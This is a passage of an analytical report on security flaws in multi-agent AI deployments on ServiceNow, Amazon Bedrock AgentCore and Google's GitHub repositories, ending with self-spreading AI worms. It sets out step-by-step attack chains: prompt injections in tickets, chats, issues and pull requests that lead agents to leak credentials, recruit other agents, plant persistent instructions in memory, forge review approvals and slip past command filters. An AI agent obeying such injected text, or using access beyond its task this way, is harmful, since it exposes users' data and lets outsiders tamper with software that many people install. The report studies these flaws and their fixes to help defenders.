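AppOmni advises customers to put powerful tools in supervised mode, in which a person must approve each action before it runs. In that mode, the administrator could have stopped the Record Management agent from copying the ticket. If someone turns on a certain system setting, however, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously, including the supervised ones. The setting was off by default in 2025, and a 2026 copy of ServiceNow's reference page still lists it as off.

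Supervision works only if the person approving an action notices that something is wrong. The administrator has just asked an agent to deal with a ticket, so a request to update that ticket will not surprise her, particularly if she approves dozens a day. Supervision also covers only the tools that someone has set to require approval. If a company supervises changes but lets agents read freely, a hidden instruction could still bring confidential records into a model's input.

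Approval also has to come from the right person. In the October flaw, the tool for creating records was in supervised mode and the agent asked for confirmation, but the attacker, posing as the administrator, gave it.

AppOmni's other main recommendation is to divide agents into teams, each with only the agents that one job requires. An agent that reads tickets then cannot find an agent on another team that edits records. This works well when the two have no job in common. But if the help desk wants agents to categorise tickets and then update them, both have to be on the same team, and the first can still recruit the second. AppOmni acknowledges that separation only limits a successful injection to what that team can do. Every agent on the team would also still run with the administrator's permissions.

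Costello also recommends monitoring agents for actions that depart from the original task. AppOmni sells a product for this, AgentGuard, which he says he built, but he gives no figures in his article for how many attacks it catches.

### What ServiceNow has changed

TechRadar reported that ServiceNow would change only its documentation. A month later, the company changed its agents' permissions. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, announced that the December 2025 release included role masking as a required setting. He does not link the change to Costello's finding, and the timing alone can't show that the finding led to it.

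Role masking applies to agents that run as dynamic users. An administrator draws up a list of approved roles for each agent, and ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, gives the rule for combining the two:

roles the agent can use = roles of the invoking user ∩ roles on the approved list

An agent invoked by an administrator no longer gets the administrator's role unless that role is on the agent's list. This should block the worst version of Costello's attack, in which an agent makes the attacker an administrator. Customers can turn this requirement off for a particular agent, though ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* recommends against it.

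Role masking would probably not have stopped the copying. An agent that handles tickets needs a role that lets it open them, so its approved list has to include that role. ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent*, from August 2026, describes an agent with only two data-access roles, including "itil", the platform's usual role for help-desk staff. This agent waits for the user's approval before it changes a record, which protects against the copying better than the role list does. This may not be the agent Costello used, because AppOmni says ServiceNow removed that one after the October report.

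ServiceNow also now denies access to agents by default, whereas earlier releases allowed it, according to its *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* for 2026. The new default applies only to newly activated installations. It would not have affected the demonstration, because the administrator was entitled to use both agents.

The same release notes list no change to automatic teams or to the "discoverable" setting. Administrators must select the chat assistants that can invoke an agent, but ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* indicates that the agent then becomes discoverable in each assistant they select. The defaults have become looser in one respect. ServiceNow's *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default* explains that new customers get some agents already switched on, starting with the release that introduced role masking.

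## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: one agent's cloud role reaches all the others

Agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for building and running agents, have their own permissions, whereas ServiceNow's agents normally borrow those of the person who calls them. Until at least June 2026, an AgentCore agent's default permissions also covered the same company's other AgentCore agents. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported in April 2026 that an attacker who had compromised one agent could use these permissions to compromise the rest. In October the security firm Zenity published AgentCorruption, an attack that began with a chat message to a single agent.

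### How a running agent gets its permissions

A company that uses AWS rents computers, storage and other services, and keeps what it builds with them in an account. AWS runs these services in groups of data centres called regions. When a program in the account needs to read a file or start another program, it sends AWS a request, and AWS checks whether the sender has permission.

Those permissions belong to a role, an identity that software can take on. Each permission pairs an action with the resources it applies to, such as reading from one particular memory store. If an engineer writes an asterisk, called a wildcard, in place of the resource's name, the permission applies to every resource of that kind, including any created later.

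According to BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, whoever sets up an agent in AgentCore attaches an execution role to it, which is the role the agent uses while it runs. AgentCore runs each agent in its own small virtual machine (a simulated computer) and delivers temporary credentials for the role to that machine. The agent's software gets the credentials from a metadata service, at an address that works only from inside the machine, and uses them for each request to AWS.

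Ordinary virtual machines on AWS have worked this way for years. Programmers don't have to write a password into their code, where someone might copy it, and a stolen credential expires within hours. But the metadata service gives the credentials to any software on the machine that requests them, and anyone who obtains them can use the role from another computer until they expire.

An agent with a general web-request tool chooses which addresses to contact as it runs, based on text in its input, whereas programmers decide in advance which addresses a conventional program contacts. If that text leads the agent to contact the metadata service, the agent can read out its own credentials.

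### The role that came with the toolkit

AWS offered a starter toolkit for deploying agents to AgentCore. A single command set up the agent, a memory store, storage for the agent's program and, optionally, an execution role. Unit 42 examined the role the toolkit created and found wildcards in four places.

The first was memory, where AgentCore agents keep recent conversations and longer-lasting notes. An agent with the default role could read and change the memory of any agent in the account if it knew the memory store's identifier.

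The role also let an agent download any container image in the account. A container image is a package with everything a program needs to run, including its code and settings. AgentCore agents are packaged this way, but much other software is too, so the permission also covered programs unrelated to agents.

Another wildcard let an agent call any other agent. In Triedman and colleagues' graph, n agents that all have the default role would therefore be connected by n(n − 1) arrows, one from each agent to every other. The printer-paper system would have six arrows instead of four, and the browsing agent could send work straight to the code agent. Twenty agents would have 380, even if they belonged to departments that never work together. A called agent acts under its own role, which may grant more access than the caller's.

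The last wildcard covered code interpreters, the sandboxes in which AgentCore agents run programs they have written. An interpreter can have its own execution role, separate from the agent's. An agent allowed to use every interpreter in the account can therefore look for one with a stronger role than its own and run code there. This confused deputy problem leads to identity escalation only if the account contains such an interpreter.

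SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* takes its title from Unit 42's name for the combined effect and credits the research to Ori Hadad. The role removed most of the separation between agents but did not make any agent an account administrator, so the name overstates the effect a little.

### From a program image to a memory

The identifier of a memory store ends in random characters, so an attacker cannot easily guess it. Unit 42 used one permission to find the identifier, which it needed to use another permission.

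1. The attacker has already compromised one agent. Using that agent's role, the attacker asks AWS for a token that opens the account's image store.
2. With the token, the attacker downloads the image of a second agent and looks through its files.
3. One of the files contains the second agent's settings, including the identifier of its memory store.
4. The attacker uses the identifier to read the second agent's conversations or to write new entries into its memory.

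Unit 42 carried out the first three steps on agents it had set up itself, and published screenshots of the token, the download and the identifier. For the fourth step, and for calling other agents and using their interpreters, it published only the text of the permissions. It is sound to infer that these actions would work, since AWS consults those permissions when deciding requests, but a company might have other restrictions that would block them. Unit 42 also assumed that the first agent was already compromised.

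*AgentCore or AgentSore*, by the security vendor Mitigant, describes a repeatable version of the attack, with a malicious agent and a victim in the same account. Mitigant attached the toolkit's role to the malicious agent itself, so this version also does not demonstrate how an outsider would gain control of an agent.

Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025, and AWS did not dispute the findings. Its security team told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles have a "flat permission structure" that departs from least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS later added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing. It advises customers to write a narrower role for each agent they put into service.

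That advice is right, but a toolkit built for quick deployment will attract people who don't want to write roles by hand. An agent that works in testing also works in production with the same role, so no one is forced to replace the role. Mitigant makes a similar point about companies that missed the distinction when they deployed, and reports that users should now move from the toolkit to a newer AWS command-line tool.

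### A chat message for the first step

Zenity published *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) on 8 October 2026. The researchers built a simple agent with Strands, a kit for writing agents, and gave it the kit's ready-made web request tool. In a chat, they asked the agent to fetch its credentials from the metadata service and send them to a server the researchers controlled, and it did. The attack worked equally well with a tool for running commands. Zenity concluded that the failure was "at the platform level, not the tool level".

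The attacker in this case is a user. A public chatbot accepts requests from strangers, so the attacker can send the malicious instruction directly instead of hiding it in a ticket or disguising it as an error message. The same request might also work from a web page that the agent reads, which would put agents without public access at risk, but Zenity did not test this.

Once the credentials reach the attacker's server, the attacker no longer needs the agent and sends requests directly to AWS, which checks them only against the role. A more cautious model could have refused the first request, but not these later ones. In the laboratory attacks and the ServiceNow demonstration, each further step depended on a model acting on the text it read, and any model might have refused.

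According to Cornelißen, Zenity found that the default role's permissions covered every AgentCore resource in the region. Unit 42 had described a similar set of permissions as covering the whole account. The two reports probably concern the same role or similar ones, although the permissions they list are not identical. Zenity's list includes permission to retrieve stored secrets, such as the keys an agent uses to log in to outside services, which can give an attacker access to systems beyond AWS.

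Zenity also had an easier way to find memory identifiers, which didn't require downloading an image first. The role could list the names under which AWS files its logs, and those names revealed every agent and memory store in the region.

| Step | Unit 42, April 2026 | Zenity, October 2026, as told by Cornelißen |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first agent's credentials | Assumed | Carried out through a chat |
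| Finding a memory identifier | Carried out, from an image | Carried out, from log names |
| Downloading other agents' images | Carried out | Carried out |
| Reading other agents' conversations | Inferred from permissions | Carried out |
| Altering other agents' memory | Inferred from permissions | Carried out |
| Calling other agents | Inferred from permissions | Carried out |
| Retrieving stored secrets | Not covered | Carried out |
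| Using a stronger code interpreter | Inferred from permissions | Not covered |

Zenity's work therefore confirms most of what Unit 42 had inferred. However, the researchers demonstrated the attack on one agent that they had built, and its compliance doesn't show how many companies' chatbots would have complied. For example, an agent with no tool for web requests or commands could not have fetched the credentials. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no sign that anyone used the attack outside the research.

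Neither team carried out the interpreter step, but BeyondTrust has demonstrated part of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes BeyondTrust's September 2026 finding that a helper for installing software packages could be made to run commands hidden in a package's name. The commands ran inside the interpreter, where the researchers read the credentials of its execution role. Code that reaches an interpreter with a strong role can therefore take that role. BeyondTrust exploited a bug in the helper rather than sending one agent to another's interpreter. The attack required a vulnerable version of the software and an interpreter with a role attached, and it did not break the virtual machine's isolation.

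### Writing to another agent's memory

Stolen credentials stop working after a few hours. To keep access for longer, Zenity's researchers wrote entries into the long-term memory of other agents. Each entry was a command to open a web address before every answer and follow the instructions there. Because the attacker controlled the address, they could change those instructions at any time without touching the agent's memory again. In the demonstration, according to Spcnet.it, the agent kept sending later conversations to the attacker.

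The attack started with identity escalation and led to goal hijack. The attacker may never have exchanged messages with the altered agents. An employee would still see the familiar company assistant and could keep giving it confidential information.

Trail of Bits' demonstration with a false preference also left a lasting instruction in memory, but there the attacker had to get a web agent to save it. With the default role, the attacker could write the entry directly. A filter on web pages or user messages would have missed it because it never appeared in either. The target's model could still refuse to follow the entry, but an agent's memory is supposed to contain what it learned from earlier work, so the model has little reason to treat the entry as suspicious.

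Removing the role's permission to write to other agents' memories prevents new entries but doesn't delete old ones. A company that suspected an attack would have to search the memory of every agent the role could reach, including agents whose credentials weren't stolen.

### What AWS changed, and when

AWS made two changes, about half a year apart. Cornelißen gives the dates from Zenity's own timeline.

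| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that an agent can read its credentials from the metadata service |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports that the default role is too broad |
| 14 February | AgentCore moves to a newer version of the metadata service |
| 25 February | AWS tells Zenity it is working on the cause; the role is the same |
| 12 April | AWS closes the first report as "informative" |
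| 22 June | Zenity checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
| 29 September | Zenity finds the role much narrower |
| 8 October | Zenity publishes |

The older metadata service returned credentials in response to a single request. The newer one requires software to first obtain a session token, using a different type of request, and then present that token when asking for credentials. Spcnet.it explains that this makes theft much harder for an attacker who can only get an agent to open an address. It hinders code running inside the machine less, because such code can make both requests, as BeyondTrust's description of the service shows. A web tool that lets the model choose the type of request might also be able to make both. The February change therefore protected against the simplest form of Zenity's attack but did little to stop an attacker who could already run code through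 the agent.

The role mattered more in that case, and it stayed unchanged for months longer. By 29 September, an agent with the default role could no longer call other agents, read their private conversations or retrieve secrets, and AWS had tightened other permissions. Zenity does not know exactly when this happened, but the earliest possible date, 22 June, is more than five months after Zenity's report on the role and seven after Unit 42's.

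Agents deployed before the change may still have the old permissions. The toolkit created each role in the customer's own account, so if AWS changed only the permissions given to new roles, existing roles keep their broad permissions until the customer edits them.

### "Expected and documented behavior"

SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* calls the problem a vulnerability. AWS rejects that label, and a spokesperson told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior" (quoted by Cornelißen). Spcnet.it found no CVE entry for the attack, whereas the flaws BeyondTrust reported in the package helper received two.

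AWS has a somewhat better defense than ServiceNow, whose agents let a user bypass a rule the customer had set. On AgentCore, the role permitted every request the researchers made, and the metadata service is meant to give credentials to software inside the machine. The customer also chose to give a public agent a tool that could contact any address. This defense does not cover a helper that runs a package name as a command, because nobody could want that behavior.

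AWS wrote the toolkit's default permissions, and a customer who wanted to keep two agents apart would have had to discover that the default connected them. Unit 42's report prompted the warning about production use, which weakens the defence that the behaviour was documented. AWS has since withdrawn the permissions that made the attack so damaging, which suggests that agents did not need them. Whether or not it counts as a vulnerability, the default was unsafe, and only AWS could change it for everyone.

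### Limiting what one agent can reach

The most direct remedy, which both AWS and Unit 42 recommend, is to give each agent a separate role that grants access only to its own resources. Zenity's chat message might still extract the credentials, but they would give access only to what the public chatbot already used. This use of least privilege doesn't depend on any model recognising an attack, but someone must work out what each agent needs, and again whenever its job changes.

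In August 2026 AWS also published a method for applying the permissions of the person making a request. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes an example in which sales and finance staff use the same agent. Each employee signs in, and their request includes a token that records their department. The database checks the token and returns only that department's records, so a salesperson cannot obtain invoices by persuading the agent to fetch them.

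AWS's claim that "no amount of prompt manipulation" can get past these limits is true only if the agent's own role is also narrow. An attacker who steals the credentials of a broad role can reach the database directly, without the agent or any employee's token. Even with a narrow role, the AWS example relies on a filter in the application to restrict the agent's document searches by department. AWS recommends separate collections with their own permissions where the separation has to be strict.

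Nor would the method have stopped the attack on ServiceNow, where the agent already worked with the caller's permissions.

AWS has since announced IAM for Agents at its re:Invent conference, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). The service gives every agent and subagent an identity that other software can verify. Separate identities make it easier to see which agent made a request and to give each one different permissions, but they don't determine what those permissions are. The starter toolkit could already create a new role with each agent, and all those roles had the same wildcards.

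## Google's code repositories: one agent gives orders to another

An attacker who controls a company's help-desk agents can reach its records, but agents that work on source code can put many more people at risk, because a malicious change to a popular program reaches everyone who installs it. In May and August 2026, the security firm Pillar published two reports on agents that Google ran on its public code repositories. The first describes a single agent that an attacker could turn against its own repository with a bug report. The second describes an agent open to the public that gives orders to another agent, which only trusted people should be able to start.

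### What a workflow does and why it holds credentials

A repository holds a software project's code and the history of its changes. In a public GitHub repository, anyone can open an issue to report a bug or a pull request to propose a change to the code. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge the change into the code.

Busy projects automate much of the related work with workflows, which are files of instructions that GitHub carries out when a chosen event occurs, such as a new issue or comment. Each job in a workflow runs on a temporary computer called a runner. Many workflows only build and test the software, but Google's also started agents to triage new issues and pull requests, which meant reading and labelling them.

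Such a job needs credentials because it acts on other systems. To add a label, it has to prove to GitHub that it may write to the repository, so GitHub gives each job a token with the permissions that the workflow's file requests. The token expires when the job ends. An agent also needs a key to reach its language model, and a job that uses the company's cloud services needs a credential for those. Maintainers can store a personal access token too, which belongs to a user account and outlives the job. An agent that reads bug reports from strangers may therefore run on a computer that holds several of these credentials.

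### gemini-cli: a bug report that runs commands

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a GitHub repository with more than 100,000 stars. Google used the agent to triage issues there. Whenever anyone opened an issue, a workflow put the issue's text into the agent's prompt and ran the agent in "yolo" mode, which approves every tool call without asking a person.

*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how Pillar first found this workflow on another Google repository, draco. The researchers opened an issue containing a hidden instruction. The agent copied the settings of the program that had started it into the public issue. These included the workflow's Gemini key and credentials that identify the job to other services. Pillar blanked the issue and told Google, which dealt with the leak in less than a day.

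Unlike most of the earlier demonstrations, this one worked on a live agent that the researchers had not set up. Lisichkin adds that the model had refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, and that Pillar's text never mentioned secrets. Six attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but the contrast resembles the one Triedman and colleagues found between false errors and direct orders.

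The gemini-cli repository was a more valuable target, and taking it over required more steps.

1. An attacker opens an issue, and the triage agent follows the instruction in it. The workflow's authors had foreseen this and kept the job's token out of the agent's environment. However, an earlier step in the job had saved the token to a file on disk, as it does by default, and the agent could read that file.
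2. The agent sends the token to the attacker's server. It then waits for five minutes, which keeps the job running and the token valid.
3. The token cannot change the code, but it can start other workflows. The attacker starts one that tests the software and directs it to a modified copy of the code.
4. The test workflow has a stronger token, which can write to the repository. The attacker's copy runs as part of the test and sends that token out too.
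5. The attacker uses the second token to add code to the main branch, the project's central version. According to Lisichkin, that code then ships to everyone who uses the program.

This attack involves only one agent. The test workflow is ordinary automation, so once the attacker has the first token, no remaining step involves a model that could refuse. The same was true once Zenity had taken the credentials from AgentCore.

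Pillar carried out the whole chain on copies of the two workflows in its own GitHub organisation, with a looser system prompt (the developers' standing instructions) for the triage agent. Lisichkin defends the change on the grounds that he wanted to show what an attacker could do after an injection, and that a system prompt is not a reliable barrier anyway. That defence is fair with regard to the permissions. The draco test also showed that an agent running from the same template on a Google repository could be injected. But the instruction on draco was simpler, and Pillar did not show the gemini-cli agent sending out a token under Google's own prompt. The chain would probably have worked on the real repository, but Pillar claims more than that when it says it "confirmed" the vulnerability there.

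### One severity score for two flaws

Google disabled the workflow on several repositories on 17 April 2026, the day after Pillar's first report. Pillar had found it on at least eight besides gemini-cli. Google's published examples and advice for other developers contained the same pattern, so projects outside the company had copied it. On 24 April, four days after Pillar submitted the full demonstration, Google released fixed versions and a security advisory. (Lisichkin's summary says the patch came two days after the report, which doesn't match either date in his timeline.)

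The advisory is reproduced in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), with a score of 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale, CVSS. It covers two flaws. First, in yolo mode, Gemini CLI ignored the detailed limits on its allowlist, the list of commands an agent may run, so a project that permitted a single harmless command in practice permitted all commands. Second, when Gemini CLI ran in an automated workflow, it trusted the configuration files in whatever folder it was working on, even if a stranger had submitted them.

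In June the configuration flaw entered the CVE catalogue as CVE-2026-12537. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the official record, describes code execution through a malicious configuration file and credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Devansh Batham. It mentions neither prompt injection nor Pillar. The configuration flaw and the prompt injection are easy to confuse because the record links to the same advisory and gives the same fixed versions.

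The severity score is therefore less informative than it looks. Pillar attributes the 10 to the allowlist bypass that Lisichkin found, but the advisory gives both flaws a single score. The CVE record also gives a 10, but for the configuration flaw alone and on a newer version of the scale. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists that flaw at 7.8 on the older version. Nobody has published a separate score for the prompt injection. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) listed no known exploitation as of mid-November, but that refers to the configuration flaw.

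The fixed version applies the allowlist in yolo mode and blocks several ways of hiding one command inside another. Its protection still depends on which commands each project allows. If one of them can read files, an injected agent can find a token on disk, so Lisichkin also tells projects to turn off the default setting that saves the token there.

### adk-python: a comment that counts as an order

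Another precaution is to let only trusted people start a powerful agent. Google had done this on adk-python, the repository for the Python version of its Agent Development Kit, which Trail of Bits used for its demonstrations. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains how an outsider could get past the restriction. The weakness was in the automation Google ran on the repository and did not affect the kit that developers install (The Hacker News, *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue*, 2026).

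Two workflows on the repository started a Gemini agent, one to carry out a written request and the other to review a pull request. Both ran when someone posted a comment that began with the agent's name. Before starting the agent, they checked that the comment came from an account with a recognised role in the project, such as member or collaborator.

A separate triage agent handled new pull requests from the public. Its three tools let it read, label and comment on them. An attacker who hijacked the agent could choose the words of a comment.

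Lisichkin noticed that the triage agent's comments came from "adk-bot", an ordinary user account and not one of the identities GitHub provides for automated software. Google's engineers had given the agent a personal access token for this account, which had collaborator status. A comment by the triage agent would therefore pass the check meant to keep strangers away from the Gemini agent.

1. An outsider opens a pull request. Its description tells the triage agent to post a comment that calls the Gemini agent and gives it a task.
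2. The triage agent posts the comment. This is a goal hijack, since the agent is now doing the outsider's work as well as its own.
3. The workflow finds that a collaborator posted the comment and starts the Gemini agent. This is identity escalation, because the outsider's words now carry a collaborator's authority.
4. The Gemini agent takes the comment as its user's request and runs the commands the outsider wants. This is unexpected code execution, and it gives the outsider the job's token.

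At first the triage agent ignored the instruction. Its system prompt told it to check pull requests against the project's contributor guidelines, and the instruction had nothing to do with them. Lisichkin then wrote a pull request that met the guidelines, with test results, and presented the comment as the next step in triage, and the agent posted the comment. Costello's ticket at ServiceNow had used a similar approach.

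Google intended the Gemini agent to use only the GitHub tools it was connected to through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources, and not to run commands. When asked to list its tools in Pillar's test, the agent included one for running commands. Lisichkin thought the agent had made this up until he checked the settings again. They contained no list of permitted built-in tools, and without one the agent could run anything.

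Nobody had designed these two agents to work together, and unlike the agents on ServiceNow and AgentCore, they had no built-in way to call each other. Their only link was a public comment thread, where one agent could post and a workflow checked for commands. That link counts as an arrow between the agents in Triedman and colleagues' graph, though an engineer would not have drawn it.

### Forging an approval

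The token from the Gemini agent's job could write to issues and pull requests, but it could not change the code, start other workflows or merge anything. This ruled out the route through gemini-cli's test workflow. Lisichkin at first thought the token was of little use.

He changed his mind after reading an analysis of a similar case on the flatt.tech blog. Permission to write to issues lets the holder edit or delete what other people have written there. Permission to write to pull requests lets the holder submit reviews, approve changes and dismiss other reviews. Google had not given the agent GitHub tools for some of these actions, so the attacker needed the token itself.

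In Lisichkin's scenario, the attacker first builds a reputation with genuine contributions, then submits a pull request that combines a real fix with malicious code. A collaborator looks it over and asks a member of the project to review it. The attacker then opens a second pull request, which contains the injection, and uses the resulting token to alter the record of the first. The attacker rewrites the collaborator's comment so that the collaborator appears to say the change looks good and ask Gemini for an automated check. The attacker also posts an approving review from GitHub's automation account, removes the request for a human review and changes the label to "approved".

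A maintainer who opened the malicious pull request would see approvals from a colleague and an automated reviewer, though neither had approved it. The automated approval would not look strange, because the same account had approved changes on the real repository before.

Pillar tested both the hand-off between agents and the forged record in its own replica, where Lisichkin's accounts acted as the collaborator and the maintainer. In Google's live repository, another researcher had already made the triage agent publicly post a chosen marker, and anyone could see that adk-bot was a collaborator, so the technical chain would probably have worked there too. It is unknown whether a real maintainer would have merged the change, because the experiment had no independent maintainer to deceive.

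### Why Google refused a reward

Pillar reported the pull-request attack to Google's reward programme for open-source flaws on 2 June 2026. On 9 July the programme's panel decided not to pay. It accepted that the token allowed tampering, but a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change. The panel does not reward reports that "require social engineering", which means deceiving a person. Google credited Pillar on its Honorable Mentions page and said it had hardened the repository. It also told Pillar that other internal processes would have prevented the attack unless the attacker deceived someone further.

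The attack stopped short of changing the code, as Google says, but it falsified the record of what others had checked. Human review only protects a project if the reviewer can trust that record. A maintainer who read every line might still have caught the malicious code, but nobody has measured how many maintainers rely on a colleague's approval instead and might have missed it.

Google does reward some prompt injection findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the company had paid an undisclosed sum for an earlier flaw involving Gemini, without publishing an advisory. In the adk-python case, the panel refused a reward because of the human step at the end. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whom to pay, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the arrangement was.

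### A command filter with a way round it

Around the time of the first report, Google added another agent to adk-python, built on its Antigravity coding agent. One new workflow analysed issues from the public and posted the results as adk-bot. Another had the agent write a fix and open a pull request when an owner, member or collaborator posted a particular command as a comment. Pillar reported on 5 June that this arrangement had the same weakness. An outsider could write an issue that led the analysing agent to post the command, and adk-bot's status would again satisfy the check.

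The goal hijack and identity escalation occur in the same places as before. The agent that writes fixes then reads the issue and all its comments, so the attacker's text can hijack that agent too.

Google had put a filter on the commands this agent could run. The filter rejected symbols that join commands or redirect their output, and it allowed only commands that began with the name of Git, which records changes to code, or of GitHub's command-line program. The agent needed both programs because its work included fixing bugs and opening pull requests.

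Git, however, can start other programs, for example to run checks automatically before a developer saves a change. A command could begin with Git and contain none of the forbidden symbols, yet still run a different program. The filter also ignored the agent's tool for writing files. An attacker could therefore achieve unexpected code execution by having the agent write a malicious program to disk and then use Git to start it.

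The attacker might not need that extra step. Both permitted programs ran with adk-bot's personal access token, so a hijacked agent could act on GitHub as a collaborator using only the programs the filter allowed.

On gemini-cli, the software had ignored the details of its allowlist, while on adk-python it applied the list, but the list did not achieve its purpose. Checking a program's name controls which program starts first, but not what that program can then do or start. Making such a list safe requires knowing the features of every program on it, restricting how the agent may use those features, and checking any files the agent can write that those programs might run. Forbidding more symbols would not have stopped the attack, because it needed none of them.

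### How far the stolen credentials reached

The job that wrote fixes held three credentials an attacker could steal: adk-bot's personal access token, a Google API key and a key for a Google Cloud service account. A video from Pillar shows an attack that starts with a public issue and ends with the theft of the bot's token. Lisichkin's report does not make clear where this test took place. The Hacker News asked Pillar about the test environment but had received no answer by publication.

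It is also unclear what the bot's token could do. The job used the bot's long-lived token, whose permissions are not public. The workflow's file requested permission to write to the code, but that applied to the temporary token GitHub creates for each job. Lisichkin acknowledges that the long-lived token's permissions may have been quite narrow, and that nobody outside Google can tell whether it could change the main branch directly. His timeline nevertheless describes the same token as "broadly scoped" without explaining how he knew, and his evidence supports the more cautious description.

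Google told Pillar that the cloud account had access to Vertex AI, its cloud service for AI models, in a project dedicated to managing GitHub. It did not disclose the account's other permissions. Google also judged the impact to be smaller than Pillar feared, because code from the public repository goes through an internal import and review before it reaches the company's codebase. This process would help keep malicious code out of Google's own copy, but if the token did allow an attacker to change the public repository, it would not protect anyone who took code directly from there.

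| | gemini-cli | adk-python, pull-request attack | adk-python, code-fixing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents involved | One | Two | Two |
| What gives the attacker more authority | A stolen token starts a workflow with a stronger one | A comment from adk-bot | A comment from adk-bot |
| Where the attacker's code runs | Triage job, then test job | Gemini agent's job | Code-fixing agent's job |
| Most the attacker is known to gain | Write access to the code | Power to edit comments and approve changes | Theft of adk-bot's token, with unknown permissions |
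| Where Pillar tested it | Injection on draco, full chain on copies | Pillar's replica | Unclear |

On gemini-cli, the attacker's commands ran first and led to a more privileged identity, whereas on adk-python the outsider gained a collaborator's authority before any command ran. A perfect command filter on adk-python would have limited what the second agent did, but the agent would still have started work on the outsider's orders.

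### An account for the agent

Google removed the new agent's workflows in a patch dated 9 June, four days after Pillar reported them. The patch deletes three files: the two workflows used in the attack and one that analysed pull requests. According to the accompanying note, they processed untrusted content while holding broad repository credentials. The Hacker News checked on 4 August and found none of the three in the repository. Deleting the workflows closes this route completely, but the maintainers also lose the automation. Google has not publicly said what it changed to block the pull-request attack. A decision on a reward for the second report was still pending when Pillar published.

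Both attacks depended on an agent having the same kind of account as a person. The check for collaborators made sense when every collaborator was a person who chose what to write. Once an agent had the same status, anyone who could influence its output could use that status. The agent was a confused deputy, and so in a way was the workflow, because it checked who had posted a comment but not where the text came from.

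Pillar recommends giving bots separate identities with fewer permissions. Google has moved toward this in its advice for agents built with its kit. In a reference design from August, described in Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026), Google recommends a separate service account for each agent. On adk-python, however, a separate identity would have helped only if the workflow had refused orders from it, because a bot with its own account and collaborator status would still have passed the check.

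Pillar also recommends a more direct fix, which is to start a powerful agent only with a signal that untrusted text cannot produce. A comment is a poor choice because triage agents write comments. It would be better to require a maintainer's approval through a control that no agent has a tool to operate, although this would take the maintainer slightly longer.

### Whether this was the first case

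In his August report, Lisichkin calls the adk-python attack the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production environment. In *I'll just call you*, his poster for the DEF CON security conference, he says only that it was "one of the first documented" routes of this kind to compromising widely used software.

The poster is closer to the truth. AppOmni had published its agent-to-agent attack on ServiceNow's commercial product nine months earlier. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026), which appeared three weeks before Pillar's report, describes how one compromised agent on a Google platform could take over every other agent in the same project, but by then Pillar had already reported its own findings to Google privately.

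Costello tested agents he had deployed himself, whereas Google was running both of the adk-python agents for real work. Pillar's finding therefore shows that a large company had made this mistake in a live system, not merely that its customers could. But Pillar tested the pull-request attack on a replica, so by the stricter standard it did not exploit one agent through another in production either. Its live exploitation, on draco, involved only one agent. Pillar also has a commercial reason to prefer the stronger claim, since it sells a product that scans for such workflows and announced it two days before the gemini-cli report.

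OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an entry in a public monitor of AI harms, classifies the case as an incident on the grounds that the harm was "not merely potential". The OECD labels this assessment as AI-generated and names no victim. The Hacker News found no evidence of a real attack or of a tampered release of the ADK. Pillar did give Google a log of other people's attempts to manipulate the agents on adk-python through injection, but it does not report that any of them had used one agent to start another.

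## Instructions that spread from agent to agent

On adk-python, a single comment carried an outsider's instruction from one agent to another. In a longer chain, the attacker's target may be several handovers away from the agent that reads outside text. Suppose a company has four agents in a row. The first reads incoming documents, the second summarises them, the third looks up customer records and the fourth writes and runs code. An instruction hidden in a document reaches the fourth agent only if the first three repeat it.

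A malicious instruction might well not spread from agent to agent. Summaries tend to leave out stray sentences, and an agent that rewrites its input can garble the instruction without recognising it as an attack. Even if each agent passed the instruction on 90 per cent of the time, it would survive five handovers only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent of the time.

Attackers can improve these odds by writing a text that instructs the model both to carry out some task and to include the whole text in its answer. The next agent receives that answer as another agent's work, with the same two instructions in it. The attacker doesn't need to know how many agents there are, because each agent that obeys passes the instructions on. Researchers call such a text a worm, after the programs that copy themselves from one computer to another.

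Instructions can also spread through shared files rather than messages. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes work by Elad Meged of Novee Security, one of the two people who found the Gemini CLI configuration flaw. He also examined Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. When several stages of a job share a folder, a later stage can treat what an earlier one wrote there as trusted, so an instruction could remain in a file until another agent opened it.

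### A worm in the mailbox

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built an early version for email and described it in March 2024 in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. Their simulated email assistants drafted replies using older messages in the user's mailbox.

1. The attacker emails a user, and the assistant stores the message with the rest.
2. Later the user has to answer someone else. The assistant searches the store for relevant messages and puts the attacker's among them into the model's input.
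3. The model writes a reply that contains the attacker's text, along with personal data from the other messages.
4. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the process can start again from there.

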